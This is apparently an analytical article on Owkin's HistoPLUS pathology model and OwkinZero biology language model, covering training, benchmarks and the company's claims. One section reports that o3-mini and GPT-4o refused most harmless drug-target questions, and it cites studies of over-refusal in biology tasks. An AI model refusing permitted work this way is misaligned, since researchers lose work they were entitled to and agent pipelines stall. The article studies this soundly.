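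Bioptimus, a company that builds AI models for biology, trained H-Optimus-0 on more than 500,000 tissue slides. Bioptimus and Owkin then used distillation to develop a smaller model, H0-mini. H-Optimus-0 has 1.1 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as H0-mini. In distillation, both models process the same images, and the small one learns to produce numbers similar to the large one's, for the whole image and for each patch. Nobody has to label any cells at this stage.

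Adjadj and colleagues connected the CellViT decoder to seven encoders and trained each combination on the same labelled cells. Five of the encoders had learned from tissue slides, and the other two were versions of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general model for outlining objects in pictures. The tissue encoders were better at identifying cell types than SAM encoders of the same size. The largest tissue encoders were little or no better than H0-mini, even though the small model can't copy everything from a larger one. Owkin chose the combination with H0-mini and named it HistoPLUS.

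### Choosing which cells to label

The decoder needs labelled cells, and only trained pathologists can label them well. Common cell types make up most of the labels in such datasets. In Lizard, a public dataset of colon tissue, neutrophils account for less than 1% of the labelled nuclei.

Owkin used active learning, in which software helps choose the examples that people label next. It started with slides from TCGA and selected tiles in three ways:

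- It grouped similar-looking tiles and sampled from different groups, so that the dataset covered many kinds of tissue.
- It trained small classifiers to predict whether a tile contained a rare cell type, then picked the tiles with the highest scores.
- It ran several classifiers on the same tile and looked for tiles on which they disagreed, since a label there would teach the model more.

After pathologists labelled each batch, Owkin retrained the classifiers and chose the next batch. It used the small classifiers in place of the full model, which would have been slow and expensive to retrain each time.

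The finished dataset, HistoTRAIN, has 108,722 nuclei of 13 cell types, from 739 slides. Neutrophils make up 5.9% of the nuclei. Some types are still very rare, such as dividing cells, which account for only 0.21% of the nuclei, or about 230.

The pathologists clicked on the centre of each nucleus and chose its type, and another model, NuClick, drew the outline. This saved a lot of work, but it means HistoPLUS learned to outline nuclei from NuClick's output. Owkin used the same method for the test data, so HistoPLUS's score for outlining mostly measures agreement with NuClick.

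It isn't clear how many cancers the training set covers. The paper lists six: bladder, colon and pancreatic cancer, mesothelioma and two kinds of lung cancer. But its description of the methods adds breast and ovarian cancer, and Bannier, one of the paper's two joint first authors, later wrote that the model had trained on all eight. The paper uses breast and ovarian tissue to test how well HistoPLUS handles cancers it has never seen. If Bannier is right, that test only shows how well it handles new patients with cancers it has already seen.

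### How Owkin tested it

Owkin ran the main test on 248 slides from MOSAIC, its project with partner hospitals. These patients weren't in TCGA, and the slides came from different laboratories, so the test is much harder than one that uses held-back training data.

Pathologists often disagree about cells on an H&E slide, so Owkin assigned each tile to three of its nine pathologists, and two or three of them labelled it. Owkin kept a nucleus in the test set only if at least two of them had marked it, and used the cell type that most of them chose. If there was no majority, any of their answers counted as correct. The final test set had 69,108 nuclei in 530 tiles.

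This procedure is careful, but the paper doesn't report how well a single pathologist would score against the consensus. Without that, it is hard to know how much of the model's error comes from cells that experts can't reliably identify either.

The test tiles also contain more rare cells than ordinary tissue does. To get enough of these cells to measure performance, Owkin picked only a third of the tiles at random. It picked another third because they probably contained eosinophils and the rest because they probably contained neutrophils. A whole slide has many more other cells for each eosinophil, so the model has more chances to mistake another cell for one. Scores for eosinophils and neutrophils could therefore be lower in practice.

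### What an F1 score measures

Owkin's releases refer to "classification accuracy", but the paper reports F1 scores. Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are correct, which is misleading for rare cells. If one cell in 50 is an eosinophil, a model that identifies none of them can still be 98% accurate.

The F1 score for a cell type combines two questions: how many of the cells with that label really are that type, and how many cells of that type the model found. In its standard form,

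F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct labels (true positives), FP is the number of cells that wrongly received the label (false positives), and FN is the number of cells of that type that the model missed or called something else (false negatives).

Suppose a tissue sample contains 100 plasma cells. The model labels 80 cells as plasma cells and is right about 45 of them. It therefore has 35 false positives and misses 55 plasma cells, so its F1 score is (2 × 45) / (2 × 45 + 35 + 55) = 0.50. A perfect model would score 1, and the model that never finds an eosinophil would score 0 for eosinophils.

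### How accurate is HistoPLUS?

HistoPLUS finds nuclei fairly well. Its detection score, which works like an F1 score for nuclei of any type, was 0.753 (95% confidence interval 0.742 to 0.763). A detected nucleus counted as correct only if its outline overlapped enough with the one in the test data.

Naming the cells is harder. The table shows the F1 scores for nine of the 13 cell types, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first six are the types available in Claude. The last column shows the scores for CellViT with SAM-H, the model used in the 23.7% comparison. SAM-H is the larger of the two SAM encoders.

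| Cell type | HistoPLUS | CellViT with SAM-H |
|---|---|---|
| Lymphocytes | 0.688 (0.656–0.716) | 0.653 (0.614–0.685) |
| Cancer cells | 0.583 (0.544–0.619) | 0.531 (0.491–0.567) |
| Plasma cells | 0.483 (0.433–0.529) | 0.387 (0.337–0.435) |
| Eosinophils | 0.456 (0.372–0.520) | 0.391 (0.300–0.462) |
| Fibroblasts | 0.377 (0.353–0.400) | 0.386 (0.359–0.408) |
| Neutrophils | 0.245 (0.181–0.315) | 0.247 (0.181–0.313) |
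| Normal epithelial cells | 0.422 (0.279–0.536) | 0.121 (0.053–0.207) |
| Smooth muscle cells | 0.403 (0.282–0.515) | 0.245 (0.125–0.369) |
| Endothelial cells | 0.333 (0.292–0.378) | 0.212 (0.175–0.256) |

The score for plasma cells is close to the one in the worked example, where the model missed more than half of them. The result for neutrophils is much worse. The paper's main test doesn't support Owkin's claim, in a case study on its website, that Pathology Explorer can robustly detect and classify neutrophils.

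The neutrophil score was almost twice as high, at 0.475, when Owkin trained the model on part of the TCGA data and tested it on the rest. Researchers who use Pathology Explorer in Claude work with TCGA slides, so their results may be closer to this. But the drop on MOSAIC suggests that how well the model recognizes neutrophils depends partly on how particular laboratories prepare and scan their slides.

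The scores also vary between cancers. Owkin's sample question for Claude is about plasma cells in bladder cancer, for which the model's F1 score was only 0.332 (0.162–0.486), even though its training data included bladder tumours. Checking the tile images is therefore especially important for that question.

HistoPLUS was good at finding nuclei in breast and ovarian tissue, and its score of 0.799 for lymphocytes in breast tissue was its best for that cell type in any cancer. It did poorly on rarer cells, scoring 0.296 for plasma cells in breast tissue and 0.330 in ovarian tissue. It scored 0.250 for eosinophils in ovarian tissue, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.889, which is too wide to judge how well it identifies them.

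### Where the 23.7% comes from

The paper reports a 23.7% improvement in "overall F1 classification score" over CellViT with SAM-H. Its supplementary tables show that this is a relative gain. Averaged over the 13 cell types, the F1 score rose from about 0.31 for CellViT with SAM-H to 0.39 for HistoPLUS, an increase of about a quarter, but only 0.08 on the scale from 0 to 1.

The 23.7% improvement is relative, though readers could easily mistake it for a gain of 23.7 percentage points. It would raise a score of 0.40 to 0.49, while a gain of 23.7 percentage points would raise it to 0.64. The paper's other headline figure, a 5.2% gain in detection, is also relative, as the score rose from 0.716 to 0.753.

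The published scores give a gain of 25.1%, not 23.7%. The difference probably comes from a copying error, because the table has the same score and interval for dividing cells as for neutrophils. A score of about 0.19 for dividing cells would make the gain 23.7%. It would also fit the paper's separate results for them of 0.200 in the cancers it says were in the training set and 0.172 in the other two.

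A more serious problem is that the average gives all 13 cell types equal weight. More than half of the gain comes from three of them: normal epithelial cells, smooth muscle cells and endothelial cells (which line blood vessels). Pathology Explorer doesn't offer any of these in Claude. For the six types it does offer, the average score rose from 0.43 to 0.47, a relative gain of about 9%. The score for plasma cells improved by 25%, but the scores for fibroblasts and neutrophils didn't improve at all.

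The comparison was fair because Owkin trained both models on the same labelled cells with the same decoder, so the gain shows the benefit of an encoder already trained on tissue images. For the same reason, it doesn't show how HistoPLUS compares with complete systems that other groups built and trained. SiliconANGLE wrongly described the rivals as other "agents", since the other model was also an image model.

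In Owkin's own test, a model that used UNI 2, a much larger tissue encoder, was slightly more accurate than HistoPLUS, beating CellViT with SAM-H by 26.7%. Owkin chose H0-mini for HistoPLUS because it was nearly as good and much cheaper to run, which is sensible for a tool that has to process thousands of slides.

### Checking the other claims

The claim of "five times fewer parameters" is correct. The complete model has about 146 million parameters with an encoder of H0-mini's size, and about 748 million with one of the largest encoders. The smaller version also uses about half as much memory during training.

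The paper does not support the claim that computing time falls "from weeks to hours" compared with larger models. In the paper, the larger models took 2.1 times as long, so a job that takes them two weeks would still take the smaller model almost a week.

Adjadj and colleagues report that on a Tesla T4, an Nvidia chip, HistoPLUS typically takes 20 to 40 minutes to process one slide from a surgical operation. That isn't especially fast, since one chip would need about three to six months to process 6,000 slides. A company with 100 chips could finish in one or two days, but even a larger model would need only about twice as long on the same chips.

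Owkin says the models behind Pathology Explorer were trained on slides from its hospital network. That is also hard to reconcile with the paper, in which all the labelled training slides came from TCGA. The MOSAIC slides did come from Owkin's partners, but Owkin used them to test the model. The claim would be partly true if some of the half a million slides used to train H-Optimus-0 came from the hospital network, which is possible, but HistoPLUS would still have learned to classify cells from public TCGA slides.

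HistoPLUS learned to recognise cells from images and pathologists' labels, not from gene activity or medical records, so Owkin's description of the training data as "multimodal" doesn't fit it either. Owkin does have multimodal data, but this tool is a poor example of that data's value.

Owkin has given at least three figures for the number of labels. An earlier version of its documentation, *Pathology Explorer MCP*, said the tool had trained on more than 200,000 expert annotations. The current version says "more than 100,000 annotated nuclei", which matches the paper. The older figure may come from the test data, for which the pathologists made 212,992 marks before Owkin combined them. Those marks include several for the same nucleus, and the model didn't train on them. Another Owkin page, *AI can see the cell-types in a histology slide*, says "millions", far more than the paper reports.

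Sources differ on the model's name. Owkin's infrastructure release says that Pathology Explorer was built on HIPE, the Histo Interpretability Prediction Engine, and SiliconANGLE repeated this. But the performance figures in the release are those of HistoPLUS, and both the case study and the current documentation link Pathology Explorer to the HistoPLUS paper. HIPE was probably a predecessor or an internal name. There seems to be no paper about HIPE, so readers who want to check the claims will need the HistoPLUS paper.

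### HistoAtlas and the lack of independent tests

Owkin released the trained model, so other researchers can check its work. The largest published use so far is Bannier's HistoAtlas, which ran HistoPLUS on 6,745 TCGA slides, one per patient, from 21 kinds of cancer. The model identified more than 4.4 billion cells.

HistoAtlas gives some reason to think the measurements are useful despite the modest F1 scores. In breast cancer, tumours in which HistoPLUS found more lymphocytes also tended to have higher activity of CD8A, a gene typical of the immune cells that kill tumour cells. The correlation was 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means both measures rank the tumours identically. The gene data came from a separate laboratory measurement, so the model can't have produced this agreement by itself.

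A model can be wrong about many individual cells and still rank tumours reasonably well. If it missed half of the lymphocytes in every tumour, for example, the tumours with the most lymphocytes would still rank highest. But the ranking can be wrong if the model misses a larger share in some tumours than in others. Bannier found signs of this in prostate, liver and thyroid cancer, where the model detected too few cells, so dividing and dying cells appeared to make up too large a share of the total.

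HistoPLUS wasn't trained on these three cancers or on ten others in HistoAtlas. The problem is at least as widespread in Claude, where at least 18 of the 26 cohorts are cancers that weren't in HistoPLUS's training set. Within individual cancers, the hospital that supplied the tissue also accounted for 3% to 29% of the variation in Bannier's measurements, although some of this may reflect real differences between patients.

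Bannier also left plasma cells out of all measurements in HistoAtlas, without giving a reason. The atlas therefore can't help a researcher check the answer to Owkin's sample question about bladder cancer.

HistoAtlas isn't an independent test of HistoPLUS, because Bannier helped develop the model. It also has no new pathologist labels to check the 4.4 billion cells against. The agreement with gene activity is good evidence for lymphocytes in breast cancer, but it may not extend to neutrophils or other tumours.

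No outside group appears to have published an accuracy test of HistoPLUS. *CellPrior-Net* (2026), which presents a new model for finding and classifying nuclei, compares eleven systems but not HistoPLUS. Owkin's 23.7% gain was over the older CellViT design, whose developers have since published a successor that uses foundation models, which are large models pretrained on unlabelled data (Hörst, Rempe and colleagues, *CellViT++*, 2026).

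An independent test should be fairly easy to run, because the model is already available in LazySlide, a software library for analysing tissue slides. Companies should check the licence first, because the paper says Owkin released the model under terms that allow commercial use, while LazySlide lists a licence that forbids it. A laboratory that wants to use HistoPLUS on its own slides could best test it by having pathologists label a few hundred cells of the relevant type and comparing their labels with the model's.

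## How was OwkinZero trained to reason about biology?

To make OwkinZero, Owkin gave general language models multiple-choice questions about biology and rewarded them for picking the right answer. During training, nobody showed the models examples of good reasoning or checked the reasoning they wrote. Bigaud and colleagues described the method in detail in August 2025, but Owkin has published almost nothing about how it trained the newer version it announced with Nvidia.

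### Why Owkin rewarded answers

The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, but biology has few of these. An experiment can show that a drug disturbs a pathway (a set of genes and proteins that work together) in lung cancer cells, but it doesn't explain why.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards needs only the correct result, which a simple program compares with the model's final answer. Owkin took the approach from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The approach had already worked in mathematics and programming, where programs can also check answers.

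One weakness is that the model gets a single score at the end of a long answer. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that such a sparse reward makes it hard to tell which steps deserve credit. If an answer includes a false statement about a gene but ends with the right letter, training makes the false statement more likely too. Two-option questions make this worse, because a model that guesses will be right half the time on average.

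*CellDuality* makes the more basic objection that most biological outcomes can't be verified. Checking a newly generated gene sequence, for example, is usually infeasible. Owkin avoided this problem by asking only questions whose answers it already had. Bigaud and colleagues accept that the multiple-choice format is a limitation, and they expect open-ended questions to be harder and to teach the model to reason more freely.

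### The eight question sets

Every question has two options. The samples below are in plainer words than the originals.

| Question set | Source | Training / test questions | Sample question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and supporting tissue | MOSAIC | 1,092 / 81 | In bladder cancer, which gene is less active in the tumour than in its supporting tissue, AFAP1 or BPIFA1? |
| Tumour and healthy tissue | TCGA | 49,488 / 1,758 | In papillary kidney cancer, is HERC3 more active in the tumour or in healthy tissue nearby? |
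| Gene features | MOSAIC | 127,069 / 22,484 | Is PLEKHG6 more active in bladder tumours than in a normal spleen? |
| Gene signatures | TCGA and DSigDB, a database of drug signatures | 35,969 / 1,600 | Is the signature of l-thyroxine more active in bile duct cancer or prostate cancer? |
| Blocking a drug target | Private experiments from Ginkgo Bioworks | 23,169 / 2,731 | Would a drug that inhibits PIK3CA change the activity of UBL3 in bladder cancer cells? |
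| Drug effects on pathways | Tahoe-100M and Reactome | 8,000 / 2,000 | Which pathway does saquinavir change most in A549 cells, and in which direction? |
| Target profiles | UniProt, patents and clinical trials | 2,482 / 276 | Can antibodies target PRDX5? |
| Binding sites | TOUGH-M1, a set of protein structures | 7,141 / 376 | Which of these two sites on a protein is better suited to a drug? |

A gene signature is a list of genes whose activity researchers measure together. The signatures here are lists of genes linked to particular drugs.

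Owkin advertises more than 300,000 questions, but these sizes add up to 285,716, including 31,306 for testing. More than half of the 285,716 questions are in the gene features set. OwkinZero improved less on this set than on any other it was trained on.

Owkin deliberately made some of the comparisons clear-cut. In the set on tumour and healthy tissue, it kept only genes that were more than twice as active in one tissue as in the other, and only if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. For the two largest sets, Owkin also had another language model reword the questions, without seeing the answers, so that OwkinZero couldn't rely on a fixed template. For example, "expression" might become "transcript abundance".

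In the binding sites set, the "verifiable" answer comes from a program, Fpocket, rather than an experiment. The right answer is the site that Fpocket scored higher. Fpocket works from the protein's three-dimensional structure, while the language model is given only the amino acid sequence and a list of the amino acids at each site. In both examples in the paper, the right answer is the site with the longer list (18 amino acids to 9, and 22 to 4). If this pattern is common, a model could do well on these questions by choosing the longer list, but two examples can't show how common it is.

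### From a drug experiment to a question

Tahoe-100M is a public dataset on how about 1,100 drug treatments affect gene activity in 50 cancer cell lines. Owkin turned it into questions in five steps:

1. Take one combination of drug, dose and cell line, such as the HIV drug saquinavir at 0.05 micromoles per litre in A549 lung cancer cells.
2. Compare treated cells with untreated ones, and rank the genes by how their activity changed.
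3. For each pathway in Reactome, a public catalogue, check whether its genes cluster near the top or bottom of the ranking.
4. Discard the pathways that could easily have moved by chance. The right answer is the remaining pathway with the largest score, together with the direction of the change.
5. Add a wrong answer and put the two options in random order.

For saquinavir, the right answer was increased activity in a pathway through which the first SARS coronavirus interferes with protein production. The wrong option was decreased activity in genes that help take apart nuclear pores, the channels into the cell's nucleus.

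This answer seems very hard to reach by reasoning alone. Saquinavir blocks an HIV enzyme that human cells don't have, so knowing how the drug works is little help. The model may instead learn which pathways tend to respond to drugs in general, which is useful but not the same as understanding saquinavir.

Owkin drew some wrong options from all pathways and others only from pathways that had also changed significantly. The second kind is harder because both pathways responded to the drug, and the right answer is the one with the larger score.

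### Keeping the test questions new

Owkin tried to make sure that the model couldn't pass its tests by remembering the training questions. It was strictest with the pathway set, in which no drug or cell line appears in both parts. Separating the pathways took more work because related ones share many genes. Reactome arranges its pathways in a hierarchy, so Owkin assigned whole branches, such as the immune system or the cell cycle, to either training or testing. It then checked for remaining overlap with the Jaccard similarity:

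J = (genes in both pathways) / (genes in at least one of them)

Two pathways of 50 genes each that share 20 have a similarity of 20 / 80 = 0.25. Owkin dropped any test pathway with a similarity above 0.3 to any training pathway. Two pathways of this size exceed that cutoff if they share 24 or more genes.

Most of the other sets have similar safeguards. The questions on tumour and healthy tissue test the model on new genes in three new cancers (clear-cell kidney, endometrial and rectal). The 81 test questions on tumour and supporting tissue are all about breast cancer, which that set's training questions don't cover. In the Ginkgo set, the training and test questions share no drug targets, genes or pathways.

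The target profiles are the exception because Owkin split them at random, so the same question can appear in both training and testing. Some questions have contradictory answers. For example, the right answer to a question about whether small molecules can target the protein NIK is "yes" in one copy and "no" in another. Bigaud and colleagues disclose this in their supplement, although the main text says that no gene, cancer or drug in a test set also appeared in training.

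There may be another leak between the sets. Bigaud and colleagues describe a separate split for each set, but no common list of genes excluded from all training. A gene held back from the questions on tumour and healthy tissue could therefore appear in the gene features set, which includes almost the same question. The cancer would often be different, but a gene that is overactive in one cancer is often overactive in others. This wouldn't affect models trained on a single set, but it could make OwkinZero, which trained on seven of the eight, look better at generalizing than it is.

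### Training, step by step

Owkin started with two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, and trained each on a mixture of the question sets. It left out the questions about binding sites so that it could test the models on a kind of question they hadn't been trained on. It also trained seven specialist versions of the smaller model, each on one question set.

Owkin trained OwkinZero on far fewer than the 300,000 questions stated on its product page. Excluding the test questions and those about binding sites leaves about 247,000, and Owkin sampled roughly 5,000 of each "question type". If a type means a whole set, the total was about 29,000. If it means each kind of question within a set, the total could be much higher, but the short training time makes the lower figure more likely.

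For each question, the model wrote ten answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the ten differed in their reasoning and often in their conclusions. A program then scored each answer in four ways, with equal weight:

- **Format:** 1 point if the reasoning and the final answer were each inside the correct pair of markers.
- **Tags:** a quarter of a point for each of the four markers that appeared exactly once.
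- **Valid choice:** 1 point if the final answer exactly matched one of the options.
- **Correct choice:** 1 point if it matched the right option.

A well-formatted answer therefore scored 4 if it was right and 3 if it was wrong. The three points that had nothing to do with biology mattered only until the model learned the format. After that, every answer earned them, and the training algorithm used only the differences between answers' scores.

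That algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek developed for a mathematics model. Some older methods train a second model to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO saves this expense by comparing each answer with the others to the same question. It gives answer *i* an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Rᵢ is the answer's score, μ is the mean score of the ten answers, σ is their standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

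Suppose all ten answers are well formatted and four are right. Four answers then score 4 and six score 3, so the mean is 3.4 and the population standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. Each right answer has an advantage of (4 − 3.4) / 0.49 ≈ +1.22, and each wrong one has (3 − 3.4) / 0.49 ≈ −0.82. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make every word of the right answers more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely.

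Dividing by σ gives more weight to unusual results. If only one of the ten answers is right, its advantage is +3, while each wrong answer gets about −0.33. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the guide to the software Owkin used, warns that this scaling can bias training according to a question's difficulty.

If all ten answers are right or all ten are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This becomes more common as the model improves. When it has a 95% chance of getting a question right, all ten answers are right about 60% of the time.

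Owkin trained the model on each question only once, to reduce the risk that it would lose abilities it already had. Training the larger model on the mixture took about 18 hours on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and the whole project used 16 of these chips over two months. That isn't much computing for a language model of this size, so a well-funded competitor could easily copy the training, but not the private data.

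### Clipping, answer length and the missing penalty

GRPO normally includes a safeguard called clipping, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. Clipping compares a word's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. The usual limit is a change of 20%, according to *GRPO trainer*, a guide to a later version of the software. If a word in a right answer had a probability of 50%, the algorithm would stop raising it at 60%.

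Clipping probably made no difference to OwkinZero. Owkin kept most of the software's default settings, under which it updates the model once per batch and then generates new answers. According to Hugging Face, the clipped formula then reduces to the ordinary one, because the model being updated is still the same as the one that generated the answers.

Owkin changed how the algorithm treats long answers. The original version of GRPO averages over each answer separately, so each token (a word or part of a word) in a long answer has less influence. With two right answers of 100 and 400 tokens, each token in the short one would count four times as much, which could teach the model to keep its reasoning brief. Owkin instead divided by the total number of tokens in the batch, so that all 500 would count equally. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* notes that results with this method can depend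 on batch size.

Finally, Owkin left out the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which reduces the reward in proportion to how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. This discourages changes unless they bring enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. Calculating the penalty requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory, and several research groups had found that they could do without it. It is off by default in the software.

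Dropping the penalty was reasonable for two-option questions, but it might have helped the model keep its other abilities. Limiting training to a single pass through the data wasn't enough to preserve them, since both OwkinZero models did worse than the original Qwen3 models on the binding sites. Owkin later restored the penalty for a separate model that proposes drug targets, after that model began to give the same answer for every cancer.

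### More than one OwkinZero

The version in the paper used TRL, a free training library from the AI company Hugging Face.

In January 2026, Owkin referred to a "new OwkinZero model" that used Nvidia's NeMo RL library instead. Owkin didn't say how large the new model was, which model it had started from, what questions it had trained on or how well it performed. Nvidia added only that OwkinZero was a "frontier biology model" trained on "expansive patient data". Many of the questions used for the published version were based on data from patients' tumours, but they were about a gene or signature in a type of cancer, never about an individual patient.

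Owkin doesn't appear to have published a fuller description since. In June 2026 its product page still described Qwen3, GRPO and the 300,000 questions, with a line about Nvidia added. Owkin wrote about the collaboration again that month, but only to report that it had tested one of Nvidia's models. The closest published account of the training method is Owkin's *Unlocking the next era of therapeutic discovery*, which explains how the company used NeMo RL to train the model that proposes drug targets. That model is separate from the new version of OwkinZero, though Owkin plans to integrate it into OwkinZero.

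The published results therefore apply only to the 2025 models. Changing the training library wouldn't by itself make a model better at biology, although NeMo RL could make it practical to train a larger one. It isn't clear which version K Pro customers now use.

### Similar models

Other groups have used reinforcement learning to train biology models, and some of these models take more than text as input. BioReason uses a separate model to turn DNA sequences into numbers, and its developers also trained it with GRPO, according to *Reasoning4Sciences*. Its task is to explain how a genetic variant disturbs a pathway and leads to disease. OwkinZero covers more stages of drug discovery, but it has to infer what it can about a gene from its name and the rest of the question.

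In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative addressed the shortage of experiments. They asked a language model whether reducing one gene's activity would change another's. Where no experiment had tested this, they used a smaller model's predicted probability as the reward. The resulting models did about as well as ones trained on experimental results. This method could provide far more training questions than Owkin has, but the language model may also learn the smaller model's mistakes.

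This kind of training has become popular for predicting the effects of changing a gene or adding a drug. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* (2026) used a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters to find a "nearest neighbour" to base each prediction on. It performed about as well as a leading specialised model. *PertMind* (2026), which cites OwkinZero, also trained a language model on data about these effects.

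Owkin used reinforcement learning alone, and may have missed a benefit from supervised fine-tuning first. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 models on DNA, RNA and protein tasks. In one DNA experiment, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy on familiar pathways from about 68% to 90%. Accuracy on unfamiliar pathways peaked at about 73% after two to four passes through the data, then fell back to 68%. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning improved performance on unfamiliar material, by about five percentage points in the DNA task.

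With a fixed amount of training, a little supervised fine-tuning followed by more reinforcement learning worked best. The main experiments always started reinforcement learning from a fine-tuned model, so they don't show how much Owkin lost by skipping supervised fine-tuning. But Bigaud and colleagues also proposed adding supervised fine-tuning on carefully chosen examples of reasoning, mainly because OwkinZero's written reasoning often disagreed with its answers.

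## How well does OwkinZero perform, and can its reasoning be trusted?

OwkinZero clearly outperforms general language models on Owkin's own questions, but its average combines results that range from almost perfect to no better than guessing. Its written reasoning is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, because the reasoning sometimes supports one option when the final answer is the other.

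### Scores on the eight question sets

Bigaud and colleagues tested the models on all eight question sets, including the binding-site set, which they had left out of OwkinZero's training. The larger OwkinZero model, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 78.4%. The Qwen3 model that Owkin started from averaged 60.2%, DeepSeek-R1 59.5% and OpenAI's o3-mini 55.1%. A model that guesses should score about 50%.

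| Question set | OwkinZero-32B | Qwen3-32B (its base) | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and supporting tissue | 99.5% | 63.0% | 64.5% | 68.6% |
| Blocking a drug target | 98.1% | 56.9% | 54.3% | 51.0% |
| Gene signatures | 87.4% | 68.8% | 71.0% | 72.9% |
| Target profiles | 81.5% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 10.5% |
| Drug effects on pathways | 78.3% | 45.2% | 47.9% | 52.4% |
| Binding sites (not in training) | 71.9% | 78.3% | 74.3% | 80.0% |
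| Tumour and healthy tissue | 59.5% | 51.7% | 49.2% | 50.0% |
| Gene features | 50.8% | 53.2% | 50.4% | 55.2% |
| **Average** | **78.4%** | **60.2%** | **59.5%** | **55.1%** |

About three-quarters of the improvement over Qwen3 came from three sets: tumour and supporting tissue, blocking a drug target, and drug effects on pathways.

OwkinZero still did no better than chance on gene features, the largest set. Bigaud and colleagues suggest that the questions may contain no usable signal, or that Qwen3 never learned the necessary facts. The wording may also be part of the problem, because many of the questions ask whether a gene's activity is "high" without giving a threshold, so even an expert on the gene could disagree with the answer key.

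The smaller OwkinZero model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 76.8% and beat the larger one on six of the seven question sets used in training. The exception was target profiles, which mostly ask for known facts about a protein. Larger models usually know more, so the smaller model's lead is surprising if the other six sets test knowledge of biology. It would make more sense if both models had learned patterns in how Owkin built the questions, which a small model can learn just as well.

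### Which questions produced the scores?

The 99.5% score on tumour and supporting tissue calls for some caution. The test set has 81 questions, according to the paper, and one mistake would lower the score to 98.8%. A score of 99.5% therefore can't come from answering each question once.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results wouldn't quite explain the scores either. All 16 scores in the paper for this set match a whole number of right answers out of 1,092, which is the size of the training set and not a multiple of 81. Similarly, the scores for target profiles and binding sites match whole numbers of right answers out of 1,200, although their test sets have 276 and 376 questions.

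One possible explanation is that Owkin accidentally scored the models on up to 1,200 questions from each training set. OwkinZero would then have seen some of the questions in training, and its scores would overstate how well it handles new ones. A more innocent explanation is that Owkin took 100 test questions from each set and asked each one 12 times. That would give 1,092 answers if one test set had only 91 questions and the "81" in the paper is a typo. The paper describes the results as test scores. The published numbers aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but Owkin could settle the matter by releasing the individual answers.

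### How refusals affected the comparison

o3-mini's 10.5% on target profiles is far worse than guessing, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 9.6%. Both models refused most of these questions for safety reasons, and Owkin counted each refusal as a wrong answer. Even if o3-mini only guessed when it did answer, it must have refused about 79% of the questions. They were harmless, such as whether the well-known cancer protein KRAS is linked to toxicity.

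Without target profiles, o3-mini averages 61.4% and OwkinZero-32B 77.9%. OwkinZero's lead shrinks from 23 points to 16, and o3-mini moves from fifth to first among the seven general and medical models that Owkin tested. Counting refusals as errors is reasonable for a company that wants to know which model will be useful, but it makes o3-mini look much worse at biology than it is.

Refusals remained a problem in 2026. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same protein-design tasks with three kinds of target: ordinary human proteins, proteins from dangerous microbes, and toxins or proteins from the most tightly controlled pathogens. Overall refusal rates ranged from less than 1% to about 95%. After adjustment for task type and risk level, the odds of a refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. Claude Opus 4.7 was also worse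 than earlier versions at telling harmless requests from risky ones. The gap between its refusal rates for the two was 65% smaller, although it was no better at catching the risky ones.

K Pro can run on Claude, a general model that might refuse a request before it reaches OwkinZero. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at one step can stop an agent's whole analysis, because later steps need the result.

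Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) reports that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its biology, so a model may refuse a routine task that contains flagged keywords but accept a hazardous one hidden in a protein structure file. *BioTIER* (2026) is more encouraging. Most of the 52 models in that study answered the large majority of harmless biology questions, and models could refuse more of the dangerous questions without refusing more of the harmless ones.

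Running its own open model lets Owkin decide which requests OwkinZero blocks. This is a practical advantage, but it also makes Owkin responsible for the safeguards. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, Qwen3 Next, a relative of OwkinZero's base model, refused only 48% of the time when given 15 requests that any model should refuse.

### Does skill at one task carry over to others?

If reinforcement learning teaches a model to reason about biology, training on one kind of question should help it answer others. Owkin's seven specialist models provide a way to test this, because each was trained on a single set of questions.

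The specialist trained on blocking a drug target scored 90.8% on tumour and supporting tissue, up from 71.0% for the Qwen3 model it started from. The specialist trained on tumour and supporting tissue itself scored only 77.5%.

Bigaud and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a general skill and write in their abstract that the specialists "consistently outperform their base models" on unseen tasks. The full results are less consistent. Each specialist has seven sets that it didn't train on, which makes 49 comparisons. Scores rose in 29, fell in 19 and stayed the same in one. In 17 of the 29 improvements, the specialist still scored below 53%. Every specialist that hadn't trained on the questions about blocking a drug target got worse at them, and the same was true of the questions about target profiles. In their discussion, Bigaud and colleagues more cautiously describe biological reasoning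 as a combination of different skills.

Another possible explanation for the 90.8%, which nobody appears to have tested, is that the two sets may share a shortcut. Many of the drug questions pair a gene whose activity changed when researchers blocked the target with one whose activity didn't. In the questions comparing tumour with supporting tissue, Owkin took the right answer from the most extreme 1% of genes in the direction the question asks about. The wrong answer came from genes well short of that, most of which probably differ little between the two tissues. In both sets, a model could therefore often succeed by picking the gene that is more likely to change at all, without knowing anything about the drug target or the cancer. The model could have learned what such genes tend to have in common. It might even have remembered some of them, because the paper describes keeping test genes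 out of training only within each set, not between sets.

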